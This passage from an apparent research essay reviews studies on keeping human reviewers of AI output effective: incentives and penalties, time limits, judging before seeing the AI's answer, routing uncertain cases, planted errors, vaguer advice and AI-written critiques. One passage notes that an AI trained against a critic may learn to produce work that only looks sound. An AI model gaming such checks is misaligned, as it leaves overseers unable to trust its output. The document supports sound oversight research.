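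Participants had less than 15 seconds per answer, so their approach was hopeless, and all four groups later called it inefficient. They said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. One group linked its frustration to a sense of duty, since somebody had to be responsible for the grades and "we can't say it is the AI". Others blamed habit, because the answers were laid out like the exams they used to grade.

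Regrading everything was a reasonable way to start, because the participants knew nothing about how good the AI was and could find out by comparing its marks with their own. But someone who needs two minutes to grade an answer would need nearly three hours for all 82. An employer who allows 20 minutes has already decided that most answers won't be properly checked, and should say which ones matter.

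Participants found such goals for themselves once they had given up on regrading. Some looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and one of them enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group did. Another focused on answers with full marks, where any correction would take points away, and felt bad about harming the students. These two people had the same job title and the same 20 minutes, so the goal they chose seems to have affected how the work felt. However, the workshops did not measure how many grading errors anyone caught, and a first attempt by 12 people is weak evidence of how they would work after a month.

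Several groups redesigned the job to avoid going back to grading. Two removed the button for approving each answer, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Beck and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of what that separation might do. When people had to supply the correct figure for anything they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. Separating the two jobs therefore makes most sense where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

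Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and colleagues that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the intention to do the job properly. Pay mainly affects intention. A reviewer who has to win an argument with a manager before stopping a release, or who misses a target whenever a case takes too long, has a reason not to reject, which a bonus must first outweigh.

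Time is probably the easiest of these to get right. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, 485 people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot available, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. Among regular users of the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 12.1% when the chatbot was wrong and from 80.0% to 71.3% when it was right. Yet people with the limit followed wrong advice about as often as people without it (72.3% and 74.6%). The extra errors may have come partly from running out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. If so, more time would help people finish checking the chatbot's answers but wouldn't necessarily make them more willing to check.

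### When the law requires a reviewer

Some employers are legally required to have a reviewer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mandates human oversight for high-risk uses of AI that affect people's safety, health or fundamental rights. It is harder for a law to ensure that reviewers are able to do the job than to ensure that someone is appointed.

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes the risk as "procedural theater", in which a person is present but too dependent on the machine to be a real safeguard. It cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the law's distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because a person who relies heavily on an AI may be making the decision in name only, though that person can still take the blame.

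Warning reviewers about overreliance is unlikely to prevent it. Jain and colleagues told participants that the AI could make mistakes and asked them to be critical of it, but people who saw its reasoning and verdicts were still misled when it was wrong.

Blame is also a worse incentive than a bonus, even if the amounts are identical. Suppose reviewers lose $625 for each error they miss instead of gaining $625 for each one they find. At a 1% error rate, a careful check is still worth an average of $5 to the reviewer. But a careful reviewer misses 20% of errors and so loses an average of $1.25 per output, on top of the effort. Someone who can recognise only 10% of errors would lose an average of $5.63 per output, even when checking as hard as they could. Checking would save them only about 63 cents per output in penalties, so they would do better to skip it, reject everything or find another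 job.

A penalty can therefore improve checking only where reviewers have the skill, time and authority to catch most errors. Where they do not, it would be fairer and more useful to hold the employer responsible for the error rate and the reviewer only for the checks they had a real chance to make.

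## Can the choice and presentation of cases keep scrutiny meaningful?

An employer can also change which cases reviewers see, or what they know about each case when they judge it, without changing pay or penalties.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who must commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer have to look at the case, whereas those who see the answer first can just agree with it. Any disagreement between the reviewer's judgement and the AI's answer then marks the case for a second look.

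Suppose an AI is right on 99% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer working alone is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 108 cases, including nine of the AI's ten errors. The AI is right in 99 of those 108 cases, so the reviewer should take disagreement as a reason to look again, not to overrule the AI. To find the disagreements, the reviewer has to judge all 1,000 cases in full, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

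Seeing the AI's answer first seems to suppress useful disagreement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about AI behavior, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Without AI help, people were right 62.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet model on its own was right 65.3% of the time.

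On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time (about 500 questions). People who first saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, were right 20.6% of the time (about 280). Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison is observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the gap.

Even when people judge independently, someone still has to settle their disagreements with the AI. On 12.7% of the questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong, but on 15.5% Sonnet was right and they were wrong, so always siding with the people would have been less accurate than always siding with Sonnet.

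Researchers call prompts that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that such prompts reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

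Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which, for one-off decisions, these prompts worked more reliably than explanations. It also cites a study of 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This is discouraging, because those people are probably also the most likely to skip a check.

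Prompting reviewers to enter their own answer before they see the AI's doesn't ensure that they think about the case. A reviewer in a hurry can guess, look at the AI's answer and switch to it. Because judging first takes time, it makes most sense for a random sample of cases or for the few where an error would be very serious.

### Sending people only some cases

Another approach is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the rest. Jain and colleagues tried this with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. When agreement was 62% or lower, people decided instead.

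The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, while people, by majority vote, got 80.6% right. On the 280 sentences with low agreement, however, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they could see the evidence the AI had found but not its reasoning or verdict.

This kind of selection gives people more errors to find. The AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences it handed over, more than three times its 12% error rate across all sentences. But the gain relied on several people judging each sentence, since one person alone was right only 75.1% of the time across the full set. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards a verdict began to do harm.

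Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, offer a more general rule for dividing cases. Their AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability x that a statement was true. They adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements with x = 0.7 really were true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of these statements that people classify correctly when they can see x. The AI should decide alone when

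max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise.

To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each and paid them for every right answer. When x was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only have guessed. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI, even though they could see its estimate and could have copied it.

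The shape of V also determines whether to show people the estimate. People were right about 73% of the time when the estimate x was around 0.24 and 79% when it was around 0.81, but only 62% when it was 0.5. Replacing both low and high estimates with "about even" would therefore make people less accurate. Showing exact estimates is best when V curves upwards, as it did here. If confident estimates made people much lazier, V could curve downwards, and it would be better to hide some of them.

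In a second experiment, 2,000 other people judged statements under five arrangements. The table shows the average time per statement, counting statements the AI decided as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide with one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
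| AI decides if confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides if confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases was therefore more accurate than leaving everything to the AI or having people decide everything, and it took less than half as much human time as the latter. Once people had only the uncertain cases, showing them the AI's estimate made no clear difference. But improving on the AI alone still took a lot of human time. In the last arrangement, 16 seconds of work per statement raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or one extra right answer for about every 19 minutes of work.

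Showing people the AI's estimate reduced their effort somewhat. They spent 8% less time on each statement and were 11% less likely to click a link to a Google search. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain a statement was true than when its estimate was 0.5, probably in part because statements the AI is sure about also tend to be easier for people. Compared with seeing no estimate, seeing one above 0.75 reduced the time spent by about 7 seconds, and seeing one between 0.25 and 0.75 reduced it by about 1 second.

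Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this lost effort barely changed the accuracy of people's own judgement overall, although it lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI's estimates.

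People have less to add when the AI is better. If the AI were GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 OpenAI model, with web search, the same rule would send people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%. The result would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. This projection assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

The weak point of all these schemes is that the AI's confident errors never reach a reviewer. In Jain and colleagues' data, the AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were in the sentences it handed over. No one reviewed the other 125 or so, more than half of the total.

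Confidence can be an even poorer guide on other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, so dividing questions by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with AI. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. A perfect selector would have raised Sonnet's accuracy by nearly 13 points.

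An employer who has people review only the cases the AI is unsure about should therefore also have them check a random sample of the confident ones. If they check 5%, they will catch at most about 5% of the confident errors, but the employer will learn how common those errors are and whether the AI is deciding too many cases alone.

### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers of a very accurate AI face another difficulty because its errors are rare, and people tend to miss rare targets more often. Researchers first studied this effect in people searching X-rays and other images. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

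People's ability to recognise a target does not seem to change when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, which is how well people tell targets from harmless items, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report a target. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower, but it would have to be much lower to change the conclusion.

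When targets are rare, a stricter criterion for reporting them is partly sensible. If only one bag in a thousand contains a weapon, an ambiguous shape is probably something harmless, such as an umbrella handle. But the stricter criterion is a mistake when missing a weapon is so much worse than searching a bag needlessly that people should report even unlikely shapes. People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which they looked at fewer objects, so they sometimes never saw the target.

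Feedback after every item makes the shift larger, probably because nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find. Telling reviewers "correct" after each approval might therefore make them miss more errors.

### Planting errors for people to find

Seeded errors make targets less rare. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, bombs and knives to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards that the threat was fake. Under European rules, screeners who find too few of these fake threats must retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, relative to those that did not, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. Much of the performance data is secret, so the size of the benefit is hard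 to know.

Becker and colleagues tested seeding in the laboratory. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers mixed 50 seeded trials in with 150 ordinary ones. In one experiment, with 81 students, 80% of the seeds contained one target and 20% the other. In the ordinary trials, students' detection of the commonly seeded target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their detection of the rarely seeded target rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared among the seeds.

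Eye tracking suggests that this happened because seeding made people look first at letters resembling the common seeds, without making them look at more of the letters. By the same logic, a reviewer whose seeded errors are all arithmetic slips may get better at finding those but no better at noticing an invented source.

Seeding can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but these also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared having two people read each simulated scan with having one person read it among many planted tumours. With more realistic images, the planted tumours raised both detection and false alarms, with no convincing sign that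 people had become better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. The experiment had only 14 initial readers. Becker and colleagues saw no such rise in false alarms, but people made hardly any in their task because the letters were so distinct.

Seeds also give the employer a measure of how much reviewers miss. Suppose an employer slips 60 known errors into a batch of 2,000 AI outputs. The reviewer finds 42 of them, or 70%, and also finds 14 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as the seeds, 14 is about 70% of the real total, so the batch contained about

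14 / 0.70 = 20

real errors, and the reviewer missed six. With only 60 seeds, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 80%, which puts the number missed between roughly 3 and 11. Luck in finding the real errors widens that range further.

The estimate depends heavily on the seeds being realistic. If the reviewer in fact finds only half of the real errors, there were 28 and the reviewer missed 14. Airports have this problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from a European airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fake threats, but they may find a smaller share of real ones.

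Realistic planted errors may be harder to make for code or written work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how researchers planted synthetic errors in papers for the AI review pilot at AAAI-26, an AI conference. They kept an edit only if it matched the original file and the paper still compiled. These checks ensure that the edited paper is usable, but not that the error resembles one an AI would make. An employer could reuse the AI's own past errors, but only those that someone caught, which are probably easier to spot than the rest.

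Even with imperfect seeds, the employer can tell apart the two reviewers who looked alike from their approval rates alone. Out of 60 seeds, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would find about 48, and one who catches 40% would find about 24. Seeds also let reviewers earn more by checking. In this example they raise the share of outputs with an error from 1% to 3.9%, so if the employer also pays the bonus for caught seeds, the $625 bonus calculated earlier falls to about $161. The main costs are making the seeds, paying people to review them and removing every one before the work goes out.

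### Weaker or vaguer advice

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent longer on each application when their AI was less accurate. This suggests that employers might deliberately weaken the AI's advice to keep people alert, either by using a worse AI or by hiding some of a good one's output.

Using a worse AI is hard to justify. It introduces errors that reviewers must catch, and there is only weak evidence that Dell'Acqua's recruiters caught enough of them to benefit overall. Hiding information is at least reversible, and Agarwal and colleagues tested two ways of doing it. In one, people who saw one of three broad estimates, equivalent to a red, yellow or green light, were as accurate as those who saw the exact number. They also spent the same amount of time, so the broad estimates did not increase effort.

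Hiding the estimate completely made people work harder, but accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points. This loss grows as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues project that people who could see GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates would be right 83% of the time. If people without an estimate were still right 69% of the time, hiding it would lower accuracy by about 14 points.

Vaguer advice can help if it stops people from overruling a better AI. Agarwal and colleagues describe work by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), who studied a task in which people knew nothing that the AI did not. People made better decisions when they saw a plain recommendation than when they saw the AI's full estimate. Letting the AI decide alone would have been better still, so vaguer advice is useful for an employer who has to keep a person in charge.

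The most promising version shows people the AI's evidence but withholds its verdict. Jain and colleagues found that on the uncertain sentences, search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and, unlike its verdicts, did not hurt them when it was wrong. People who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion, but the AI had done the searching for them.

### AI-written critiques

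A second AI can read the first one's work and point out possible faults. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten errors, and this critic flags eight of them along with 40 correct outputs. One in six flagged outputs is then wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall, so each check is more worthwhile. A good critique also shows reviewers where to look, which helps those who could not have found the fault alone.

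In an early success, OpenAI researchers McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise AI-written code, as reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The critics caught more bugs than contractors hired to review code, but also reported some that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore helped by filtering out false alarms, and there was little sign that they found bugs the critic had missed.

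More recent evidence comes from academic peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that some respondents to the AAAI-26 survey said the AI reviews caught technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, while others complained about the AI's factual errors and misreadings. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, at the ICLR 2025 conference, in which 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews changed them. This shows that people respond to AI criticism, but not that their judgement improved.

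Reviewers may stop examining the work and examine only the critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence and still influence which problems human supervisors notice. In the example above, reviewers may be less likely than before to catch the two unflagged errors, because a clean report makes an output look safe.

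Two AIs may also miss the same errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either source gave it could have reached 74.9% accuracy with the two models, and 78% to 79% with people and one model. A second AI could therefore have improved accuracy less than people could, although it would have been much cheaper.

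Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in peer review. AI reviewers' scores for papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. When a language model rewrote a paper without improving the science, the paper's AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average. An employer who relies on an AI critic should therefore worry about work that only looks sound, especially if training rewards the first AI for getting past the critic.

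Shi and colleagues' results show how easily AI assistance can replace a person's judgement, although they did not test critiques. In one form of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones, as in Xu and colleagues' study. On one set of factual questions, it answered 96% of the smaller ones itself, so people were mostly back to reviewing its answers. People working alone recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 84.9% for people with this kind of help and 81.2% for people who saw a list of possible answers.

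People often missed the right answer even when it was on the list. On questions about lying models, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They would have done better choosing at random from three answers. The order was random and they did not know which answer the AI preferred, so the reasons given for the wrong answers were presumably more persuasive.

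Critiques are more useful when people can check them quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. A programmer can run a test to check the critique "A charge followed by an equal refund leaves a balance above zero," but "the refund logic looks weak" is just another opinion to accept or reject. An employer can also plant errors that the critic fails to flag. If reviewers find far fewer of these than they did before they had the critic, they are relying on it too much.

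### Matching the remedy to the failure

None of these experiments measured discouragement directly. Giving people the cases where they can still beat the AI seems most likely to reduce it, but none of them tested this. The other failures have better-supported remedies, though each has a drawback.

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Delegation | Takes as long as doing the task, and people can guess |
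| Sending people only uncertain cases | Delegation and inattention, perhaps discouragement | Confident errors go unseen without a random sample |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Inattention | Mostly helps with errors like the seeds, and may raise false alarms |
| Vaguer advice | Delegation, in theory | Broad estimates added no effort, and hiding estimates lowered accuracy |
| Evidence without a verdict | Delegation and lack of ability | The benefit faded as people gained practice |
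| AI-written critiques | Lack of ability and delegation | People may rely on the critic and miss what it misses |
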